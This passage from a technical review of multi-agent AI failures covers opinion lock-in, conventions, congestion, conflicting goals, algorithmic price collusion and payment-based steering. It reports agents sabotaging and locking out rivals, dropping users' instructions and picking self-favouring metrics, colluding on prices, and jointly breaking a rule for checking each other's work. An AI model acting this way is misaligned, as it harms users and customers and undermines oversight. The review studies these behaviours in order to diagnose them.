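By this criterion, a group could lock in the disfavoured option for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would return. The paper calls the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that they hold the opposite of what they would choose from an even start, whether or not that choice is a good one.

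A temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect on a group. In one test, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents switched sides and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. With a different pair of opinions, where the bias was too strong for lock-in, 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present.

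Their theory also predicts how many stubborn agents are needed. If there are z stubborn agents for each ordinary one, the lead M that everyone sees settles where

M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M)

with s = 1 if the stubborn agents back the first option and −1 if they back the second. The group tips when z is large enough that the solution on its current side disappears. Take 50 agents with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1. If they are stuck on the option they disfavour, about 6 stubborn agents are enough to bring them back. An attacker who wanted to move them the other way would need about 15. The group's own bias helps a planner who wants to restore its preference, but 15 is still a small number of accounts for an attacker to create.

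An early sign of lock-in is that the group's current choice differs from the one a fresh agent makes when it reads an evenly split list. For agents without memory, the easiest remedy is to restart them from an even split. In the main example, with Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split always reached the preferred option. Agents with memory would presumably need their memory cleared too. If the group has to keep running, the alternative is to use stubborn agents temporarily, which has worked in simulation.

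### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents can also settle on a shared choice when none of them sees the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a *naming game* with groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt never mentioned a larger group. Every group still came to use one letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with Llama 2, the oldest.

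Some letters won far more often than others, even when the agents had no preference at the outset. In one case the researchers traced, Llama 3.1 70B agents chose between Q and M. They chose M 51% of the time on their first move, which is consistent with no preference, and 56% of the time by their third. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore succeeded slightly more often, which led more agents to use it.

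Group size affects what agents agree on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of many sizes, using each model's measured probability of choosing a word after every possible history. Above a certain size, all groups that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. With one pair of words, groups running Llama 3.1 reversed the individual agents' preference only when they had six or more members, so a pilot with five agents would have missed the reversal.

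A planner should therefore run the test several times with the group size it intends to deploy, and compare the winning conventions with the first choices of isolated agents. If the convention matters, the easiest remedy is to specify it in every agent's instructions, though neither study tested this. Mixing models might weaken a bias peculiar to one of them, but this is also untested because both studies used groups built on a single model.

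Once a convention exists, a *committed minority* can overturn it. Flint Ashery and colleagues let groups settle on one of two names, then introduced agents that always used the other. With Llama 3 70B, a minority of 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker name. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger name took a committed majority of 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B gave up the weaker name without any committed agents.

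In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds for more conventions and four other open-weight models. For one pair of conventions, 3% of the group was enough to switch the group from one to the other, while the reverse switch took more than 63%. A convention that resists one rival may give way easily to another, so a single test is weak evidence of its stability. The thresholds also changed with group size until the groups were large.

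A planner can use these tipping points to replace a harmful convention by adding a few agents that always follow a better one. An attacker can use the same method to replace a good convention with a harmful one. To measure a group's vulnerability, the planner can add committed agents to a test copy, a few at a time, until the copy switches conventions, and repeat this for each plausible rival convention. In the running group, an agent that keeps using a minority name despite repeated failures stands out, since an ordinary Llama 3.1 agent switched 97% of the time after failing on its first move. The best protection the experiments support is to start the group on the stronger convention, because overturning it takes a larger minority.

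### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model can also make the same choices without seeing one another. In Anthropic's experiment, 30 agents tried to build a game together. The 18 that gave a branch of code the same name had all started at the same moment. In several runs of a writing workshop, agents given no guidance on subject titled their first story *The Cartographer's Last Commission*. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents adopted the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. Their total earnings fell sharply.

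This similarity needs a different remedy from conformity, and the planner can distinguish the two with a simple test before launch. The planner gives the same prompt to a few dozen fresh copies that cannot communicate and counts how many make the most common choice. If copies make the same choice in isolation, hiding the others' choices won't help. If 18 of 30 copies choose the same option, two agents picked at random would clash at least 35% of the time.

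Staggered starts are easy to set up and should help where agents need to choose differently, since a later agent can see that a name is taken. Anthropic did not report a comparison between simultaneous and staggered starts. Later agents may also copy earlier ones, and a high majority force would make this more likely. Agents that can communicate do not necessarily make different choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to "each individually create something impressive", over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

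Anthropic tested assigned roles in the game-building task. One prompt told the agents to organise themselves, another specified which teams to form, and a third made one agent chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were poor. This is weak evidence against assigning roles in general, because the models also lacked the judgement to design a good game. Giving agents separate tasks may still prevent duplicated work, even if it doesn't improve the result.

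### Congestion

Similar behaviour does the most damage when agents share something with limited capacity. In Anthropic's flooded job queue, the number of requests per accepted job would have given an early warning. A single program polling 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour, so the planner could have seen the problem within minutes.

Staggered starts would not have solved the problem, because the programs kept polling after they had started. The agents needed to make fewer requests and to time them independently. Suppose seven agents share a resource that can serve two at once. If they always act alike, they overload it whenever they try to use it. If each agent instead tries with probability 2/7 in each round, independently of the others, the average demand is two, and more than two agents try in only 32% of rounds. Agents can follow this rule without communicating, but someone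 has to tell them the capacity and the number of agents. Anthropic suggested a shared forum, but did not report testing either that or random timing on the queue.

Another common suggestion is to mix different models. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this on the same kind of problem. Seven agents ran very small language models from three families. Each agent used its model to forecast the next round's demand from recent rounds, and a learned setting determined how far the agent followed the forecast or did the opposite. Johnson compared these groups with independent random choice at the right rate, as in the example above, and with identical agents that learned.

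When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, agents that chose their timing at random caused the fewest overloads, learners using a mix of models caused more, and identical learners caused the most. When it could serve more than half, the mixed learners did best and almost eliminated overload. Mixing models therefore reduced herding among the learners.

Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software. That advice depends on what the software does, because the "identical" agents in the baseline chose independently at random, whereas copies of a language model may well all decide to charge at the same time. The models tested were also far smaller than those in most current agents, and the learning came from a mechanism added outside the model.

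The agents' own scores would not have revealed the overload. With capacity for only one agent, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet one type of agent won in 84.2% of them. In Johnson's game, an agent also wins by holding back when the resource overloads, so most of those wins came from overloaded rounds.

Congestion can also occur in shared work. In Anthropic's game-building task, agents submitted changes to a shared codebase. As the group grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of changes that made it into the final version fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older Claude models. Agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. For those models, some evidence supports using a smaller group as the remedy.

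A high share of accepted changes doesn't necessarily mean that agents are collaborating. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real sharing of code. A planner who wants agents to collaborate should also measure how much of each file other agents wrote.

### Agents with incompatible goals

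Some groups fail because no outcome would satisfy all their instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one piece of software in another programming language, but named a different language to each. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting four hours, and sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: an agent shut the others out of the system.
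- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most of the conflicts that ended were over within two hours.

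The way an episode ends does not show all the damage done during it. With every model, agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. In some episodes counted as truces, a Mythos agent had first shut the others out and later let them back in. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can act forcefully faster. A planner should therefore watch for earlier signs, such as agents repeatedly undoing one another's changes or altering one another's access.

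The easiest remedy to try is clearer instructions, which could cover who else is working on the system, who decides when orders clash, and when to stop and ask a person. This may help, because the agents that made peace had often recognised that the others were following conflicting orders, and many asked for a human to step in. Taking away the agents' power to change one another's access would also prevent most of the cases in which a conflict ended by force, though Anthropic tested neither remedy.

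Even when agents agree on a truce, some users don't get what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The losing agents then dropped their users' instructions, and in one case the eventual winner had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language. The users had no say in this. Checking before launch whether the agents' instructions required different end states for the same system would have exposed the conflict while the users could still settle it themselves.

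## Diagnosing collusion that nobody instructed

Colluding agents are harder to notice than agents that clash, because their own results are good. Their customers or whoever runs the system bear the loss, so a planner who watches only the agents' earnings may mistake collusion for success. Most of the research concerns sellers that set prices. To diagnose collusion among them, a planner has to measure how far their profits exceed the competitive level and then find out what keeps those profits high.

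### The profit gain index

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, place observed profit on a scale between competition and monopoly:

profit gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if one owner set all prices to maximize total profit. If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 200 and the sellers earn 180, the index is (180 − 100)/(200 − 100), or 0.8. The index is negative when sellers price below the competitive level.

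An error in either reference point changes the index. If competitive profit were really 150, the observed profit of 180 would give an index of 0.6. In a simulation, the planner can calculate both reference points from the demand formula, but in a live market it has to estimate the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices.

A low positive score may not indicate collusion. Calvano and colleagues let their sellers choose from 15 prices, none of which was exactly the competitive price. Two sellers that competed as hard as they could but settled on the nearest price above it would score about 0.12.

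Some researchers apply the scale to prices instead of profits, and the two versions can differ a lot. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.775, the price is 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but the sellers earn 87% of the possible extra profit, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while profit falls.

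### Why high prices do not prove collusion

Sellers can also charge too much by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning sellers restricted their output, which raises prices. The restriction was even larger when the sellers had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to future profits. Such sellers cannot punish a rival for undercutting them or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably just failed to learn the best strategy.

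Even simpler software can produce high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from past sales and then choose the price that looks most profitable. Although each seller experiments independently, their prices start to move together, which pushes them above the competitive level. This is probably because a seller that ignores its rivals wins few extra customers when it happens to cut its price at the same time as they do. It then underestimates how much customers care about price and charges more.

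Economists therefore distinguish *genuine* from *spurious* collusion. Collusion is genuine when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious when the sellers have merely failed to find a profitable price cut (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025).

Customers pay the same whether sellers have overlooked a profitable price cut or avoid cutting prices because rivals would retaliate. Some researchers call any prices above the competitive level "algorithmic collusion", as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) does. But a planner needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Sellers that have overlooked a profitable price cut may start to compete if they explore more or learn what other prices would have earned. If rivals do retaliate, that information would not make a price cut more attractive, so the planner would have to make retaliation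 harder or less effective.

### The deviation test

The standard way to look for punishment is to make one seller cheat. The planner lets the sellers settle, switches off learning and exploration, and forces one of them to cut its price for a single round. That seller then goes back to its learned strategy, and the planner records everyone's prices until they settle again. If the others cut their prices in response, prices later climb back, and the cheating seller loses more than it gained from its cut, the result fits a punishment scheme.

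Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller values later profits. Suppose that each round's profit counts for 95% as much as the previous round's, and that the seller normally earns 180:

| Round | Profit without the cut | Profit with the cut | Difference, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forced cut) | 180 | 230 | +50 |
| 2 | 180 | 100 | −76 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | −36 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

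The seller gains 50 from undercutting its rival, then loses 112 when the rival reacts, ending 62 worse off. If the rival had not reacted, the seller would have finished 50 ahead, and keeping the high price would look like passing up profit.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on pairs of Q-learning sellers. Each seller could see only the two prices from the last round, which gave it 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from, a table of 3,375 values. It updated the value of the price it had just charged by the earlier Q-learning rule, with a term for the future added:

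new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The weight on the future, δ, is 0.95 here. The last term lets a seller learn that a price cut today leads to a less profitable situation tomorrow.

The sellers started by choosing prices at random and explored less over time. They exchanged no messages and knew nothing about the market in advance. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

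The average profit gain index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across all the learning and exploration rates the researchers tried, and 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In about 36% of the two-seller sessions, prices ended in a repeating cycle. A planner who tests such a group should force the price cut at each point of the cycle and average the results, as the researchers did.

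When the sellers had little reason to collude, they mostly competed. With δ lowered to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, barely above what the coarse price list alone can produce. Sellers without memory also stayed close to the competitive level. This suggests that the high prices in the main experiment were not simply the result of a failure to learn.

The deviation test showed a pattern of punishment. When both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78 and one was made to cut it, the other dropped its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the cheating seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which Calvano and colleagues argue would be unlikely if the system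 were simply drifting back to its resting point.

Learning took around 850,000 rounds in a typical setting, though profits started to rise much earlier. The sellers also learned behavior that was specific to their partners. When the researchers paired sellers from different sessions, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The new pairs then raised it almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

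### The exploration objection and the replies

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that results like these may come from poor exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. They simulated a few agents that buy and sell a storable good, with electricity batteries as the main application. Each agent saw only past market prices and its own payoffs, and the agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin trace this to imperfect exploration and show that a regulator may be able to prevent it by intervening while the agents are still learning.

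A Q-learning seller can miss a profitable chance to undercut its rival because it updates its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. It may have tried a low price a few times early on, when its rival was choosing prices at random, and earned little. By the time the rival has settled on a high price and undercutting would pay, the seller has almost stopped exploring, so its estimate for the low price is never corrected.

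Other work supports the objection. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier studies in which learning algorithms with limited exploration reached high prices, although they stored too little information to make a threat. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites an analysis in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

Calvano and his co-authors replied twice. The first reply, to a related criticism by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, was *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021). In it, they distinguished algorithms that explore at random from those that explore mechanically, for instance because they start with unrealistically high estimates and work through the prices one by one. They argued that sellers learn genuinely collusive strategies when exploration is random. In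 the second, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), they accepted that prices sometimes exceed the competitive level even where collusion is impossible, and examined how the amount and type of exploration separate spurious cases from genuine ones.

Much of the case for genuine collusion therefore rests on the deviation test. If prices can fall and recover in that way without a punishment scheme, the test cannot show whether the collusion is genuine.

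### Stricter versions of the deviation test

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and found a price index of 0.67. If both sellers in a pair charged the average price, that would correspond to a profit gain of about 0.87, close to the original result. The deviation test also gave similar results. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%.

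They then ran further checks on the same sellers with learning switched off:

- Forcing a price rise: when one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the other usually reacted just as it had to a cut. It lowered its price in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered.
- Starting from every situation: in 914 pairs, all 225 combinations of past prices led to the same long-run pattern. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, whatever had caused it.
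- Changing partners: when sellers from different pairs met, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
- Facing a real punisher: the researchers matched each seller with a program that kept its price high until someone undercut it and then competed forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.
- Finding the best deviation: they calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each seller's fixed partner. It raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average.

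A single forced price cut can lose money even though a longer plan is profitable, because the seller then returns to its old strategy and charges low prices along with its rival. A seller following the best plan would instead choose every later price with its rival's reaction in mind. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither seller tries the deviations that would be profitable.

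Some of these checks provide stronger evidence than others. The researchers acknowledge that the reaction to a price rise does not rule out punishment, because colluding sellers could punish any departure from the agreed price. The return from every starting point can also be interpreted in two ways. Calvano and colleagues found the same return in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

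The best-deviation result is the most serious challenge, but it is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both sellers were playing a best response to each other in the situations that actually arose, and that sellers gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing one move and then returning to the learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which seems to cover longer plans too. Differences in training account for part of the gap, since most of the newer pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. In five pairs that trained under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

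A planner that can copy its agents should test the copies with the price rise, the change of partners and the search for a better deviation. The search is straightforward for sellers that use a table of 225 situations. For larger agents, the planner could train a new agent against frozen copies of the old ones and see whether it earns more than the agent it replaced. If it does, the high price depends at least partly on the old agents not having tried a more profitable strategy.

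A single change of partners can test for coordination, but it would not be enough to remedy it if the agents keep learning. Changing partners broke up coordination in both studies, but the rematched sellers in the original experiment soon learned to coordinate again.

### Petrol stations in Germany

It is uncertain how much these simulations reveal about real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is an important or widespread method of setting prices. But researchers who study real sellers usually can't force a price cut or inspect the software.

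Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) worked around part of this problem in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations had bought it. The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because stations might adopt the software for reasons connected with their profits, the researchers used the adoption rate across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

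Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. If margins had risen just because the software predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, and so should stations that were the only ones in their area to adopt. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition.

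The study can't show whether the programs punished price cuts, because it observed only the prices stations charged. Its method may also have misclassified some stations, since a new manager or pricing policy could change a station's behaviour in similar ways.

### How prompt wording changes prices

Language-model agents can reach high prices within 300 rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of prices and of its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer, and it could not send messages.

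The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more.

Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, but the profit-focused prompt led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The average profit that Fish and colleagues report for the undercutting prompt corresponds to an index of about 0.55. Agents with the profit-focused prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more, so the difference in prices and profits did not come from what the agents knew.

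When the two sellers used different prompts, both still made more than competitive profits, but the one with the undercutting prompt made more than the other. A company may therefore benefit from switching to the undercutting prompt, at least until its rival also switches.

Rewording a prompt can also fail. The researchers added a line to the undercutting prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this should discourage collusion, which sacrifices a quick gain for future profits. But the index barely changed, at about 0.52, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times more likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future may have drawn attention to it.

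The same sensitivity appeared in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. On average, agents earned 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

### What sustains high prices among language-model sellers

Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans influenced their prices. They reset a run to an earlier round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, which the researchers estimated to be about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but this can't explain both effects because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

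Evidence that the agents punished one another is weaker. In ordinary play, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, sellers with the profit-focused prompt set their next price only about 0.01 lower on average, and sellers with the undercutting prompt about 0.002 lower. These figures are correlations in the prices the agents chose, not responses to a forced cut. The agents may have kept prices high mainly because they expected a cut to start a price war, whether or not their rival would have started one.

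A planner could test this by forcing a price cut in several copies of a run and leaving several others alone, with enough of each to allow for chance. Each copy should include the agents' notes and memory, and the planner should discard every copy afterwards so that the test does not influence later decisions. If rivals retaliate against the cut, deleting the fears written in the agents' plans may not be enough to bring prices down.

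Asking a model whether it would collude is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no. Searching the agents' plans for suspicious words would also have caught little, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war.

### Newer models and larger groups

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The profit index was about 0.43 using average profit and 0.60 using the median. GPT-5.2 still earned profits well above the competitive level, but apparently lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt. A price index would have hidden the lower profits, since the average price was 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Some sellers probably set prices above the monopoly level, where even a monopolist would earn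 less. In separate work, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models also tended to price above the competitive level, to varying degrees.

Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

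The agreement in the private messages is clear evidence of collusion, but matching prices alone are not, because sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price when they compete. Anthropic describes both cases as collusion but gives no profit gain index or deviation test, so it is unclear how far prices rose without the channel or what kept them high. A planner who closes a private channel may therefore lose the best evidence of collusion without ending it.

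Sellers can also collude by avoiding one another's markets, as language-model agents did when they divided up product markets in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Checking prices alone can miss this, so a planner should also check who sells what.

### Collusion outside markets

Agents can also collude against the rules of the system they work in. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported on a 2026 experiment in which pairs of language-model agents jointly broke a rule for checking each other's work in about 94% of task sequences. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

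Neither case has a competitive profit to use as a benchmark. The planner can instead give the same tasks to agents working alone or with an unfamiliar partner, and check whether they break the rules as often as agents that repeatedly work together. If they do, the fault probably lies in the individual agents or their instructions. If the agents that repeatedly work together break the rules more often, the planner has reason to examine what they have learned from one another.

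## Steering with payments when the learning rule is known

A group stays at a bad equilibrium because any agent that switches alone does worse. A planner can offset that loss by paying the agents that switch early. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026; first presented in 2024 and since revised), Zhang, Farina and colleagues work out when such payments succeed and how little they can cost. Their planner needs to know that the agents are no-regret learners and how fast their regret can grow, but not the exact formula by which each agent learns. A planner who cannot assume even that much has to estimate the learning rule first, which the next section covers.

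### The steering problem

The agents play the same game for T rounds. The planner chooses a target, which must be a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. In each round it sets a payment for every possible outcome, and the agents then act and collect the payment for the outcome they produced. Payments cannot be negative, so the planner can reward agents but not fine them.

Steering succeeds if the average payment per round and the steering gap both shrink to zero as T grows. The steering gap here measures how far the outcomes, averaged over all rounds, are from the target.

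Only payments that agents collect count as a cost, so a planner can offer a large payment for an outcome that will soon become rare.

### Payments in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt of the first section, an agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare earns nothing. Suppose the planner pays it 3.5 only in that case. If a share p of partners hunt stag, hunting stag earns 4p + 3.5(1 − p), or 3.5 + 0.5p. Hunting hare still earns 3, so hunting stag is better at every p, even when nobody else does.

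An agent collects the payment only if it hunts stag and its partner hunts hare, so the expected payment per agent is 3.5p(1 − p). The table compares this with a flat payment of 1 to every stag hunter:

| Share hunting stag | Stag earns, with 3.5 if partner hunts hare | Payment per agent | Stag earns, with flat 1 | Payment per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.55 | 0.315 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 0.875 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
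| 75% | 3.875 | 0.656 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 3.995 | 0.035 | 4.96 | 0.99 |

The flat payment only lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A group that starts with 40% hunting stag still ends up hunting hare. One that starts at 60% ends up hunting stag, but the planner then pays almost 1 per agent every round while the scheme lasts.

Under the growth rule used in the first section, the conditional payment raises the share of stag hunters in a group from 10% to 99% in 29 rounds. It costs about 14 per agent in total, however long the planner leaves the offer open. Each agent earns 1 more per round when everyone hunts stag than when everyone hunts hare, so the gain would cover that cost in about 14 rounds.

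Real agents may not follow this growth rule, so Zhang and colleagues base their argument on regret instead. Without payments, an agent that hunts hare among hare hunters has no regret. With the conditional payment, hunting stag would have earned the agent at least 0.5 more per round, so each round of hunting hare adds at least 0.5 to its regret.

If each agent's regret after T rounds is at most 5√T, it is at most 500 after 10,000 rounds, so an agent can have hunted hare in at most 1,000 of them, or 10%. After a million rounds, the maximum share is 1%. The most that an agent's partner can have collected falls from an average of 0.35 per round to 0.035, but the maximum total rises from 3,500 to 35,000.

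The general rule for games in which all agents move once, at the same time, uses payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plays its target action receives 1 whenever any other agent departs from the target, plus a small bonus, α, in every round. The payment of 1 makes the target action at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do, and the bonus breaks ties. The stag hunt has no ties because the payment of 3.5 already makes stag strictly better whatever the others do.

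If the target action is better than an alternative only by the bonus α, an agent with regret R over T rounds can spend up to a share R/(αT) of them away from the target. A smaller bonus costs less but allows more departures, and each departure triggers payments to the other agents. If regret grows like √T, the best compromise is a bonus of about T^(−1/4). The average payment and the steering gap then both shrink at that rate, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

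### Why a fixed total budget fails

The planner's average payment can shrink to zero, but steering can fail if the total is capped in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents who do well if both choose A and better if both choose B. Suppose the planner wants B and has 100 to spend. Whenever A is still an equilibrium under the planner's offers, the agents play A and have no regret. To stop A from being an equilibrium, the planner must offer more than ½ for some outcome, and the agents respond by producing an outcome that pays them more than ½ in total. This can happen fewer than 200 times before the money runs out, and from then on the agents always play A. Those rounds may add to their regret, but they still count as no-regret learners, because the total regret such learners may accumulate grows without limit as play continues.

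In the stag hunt, 14 per agent was enough because the calculation assumed a growth rule under which agents keep moving towards whatever currently earns more. The impossibility result concerns payments that must work for every no-regret learner, including a pair that behaves as if it were trying to waste the planner's money. A fixed budget may be enough for a planner who knows more about its agents, but if the planner knows only that their regret grows slowly, total payments have to keep rising.

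### What the planner can observe

In many interactions, agents move several times, and one agent's move can end the round before another has acted. The planner's task then depends on whether it sees the agents' complete strategies, including what they would have done in situations that never arose, or only the moves they made.

If the payer can read complete strategies, it can make a payment with three parts. The first is a small bonus for following the target. The second is what the agent's strategy would have earned if everyone else had followed the target, minus what it actually earned. This difference can be negative, so the third part is a top-up that keeps the payment from falling below zero. The top-up doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so the agent has the same incentives as if the others were already following the target. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no payment exceeds 3,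 and both quantities again shrink at a rate of T^(−1/4).

If the planner sees only the moves, no fixed limit on individual payments works in every game. Zhang and colleagues show this with a stag hunt for n agents. Each round is either a solo hunt by one of the agents or a joint hunt, with all n + 1 possibilities equally likely. An agent hunting alone earns ½ for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In a joint hunt, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random agent. If any agent chooses hare, the round ends and no one earns anything. If all choose stag, each earns 1. Agents choose without knowing which kind of round they are in.

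Suppose that everyone currently hunts hare. An agent that switches to stag gives up ½ whenever it is out alone. The planner could compensate it each time, but those occasions look the same after the whole group has learned to hunt stag, so the payments would never end. The only other outcome at which a payment would help is a joint hunt that this agent starts with stag and the next agent ends with hare. An agent starts a joint hunt only 1/n as often as it goes out alone, so that payment would have to exceed n/2. With 100 agents, that is more than 50, in a game whose payoffs never exceed 1. A planner who could read the agents' strategies would know whether the others were ready to hunt stag, and could compensate the lone agent only while they were not.

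Steering becomes possible again if the payment limit can rise with the length of the run, T. The planner pays every agent a small bonus when all of them follow the target. When any agent departs from it, the planner pays a large sum, P, to each agent that followed it. P grows like T^(1/8), but the frequency of departures falls faster than P grows, so the average payment still falls, although only like T^(−1/8).

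These rates are worst-case guarantees and require extreme payments. Zhang and colleagues kept P constant in their experiments and adjusted the bonus to the steering gap they observed. The agents ran CFR+, a no-regret algorithm for games with several moves. In most of the games tested, a P of 8 or less was enough for the agents to reach the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

### Targets that need advice or permanent payments

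Payments alone may not keep agents at an equilibrium in which they choose at random. For example, suppose two agents each gain 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they differ, while a third agent loses 10 whenever the first two match. In the best equilibrium for the three together, the first two choose at random and match only half the time. But they can learn to match every time, and the planner can prevent that only with payments that never fade.

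The remedy is advice, a private recommendation to each agent before it acts. "Follow the recommendation" is a single fixed strategy even if the recommendations are random, so the planner can steer agents to it with the payments already described. Advice also lets the planner reach *correlated equilibria*, in which the recommendations coordinate the agents' choices and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation.

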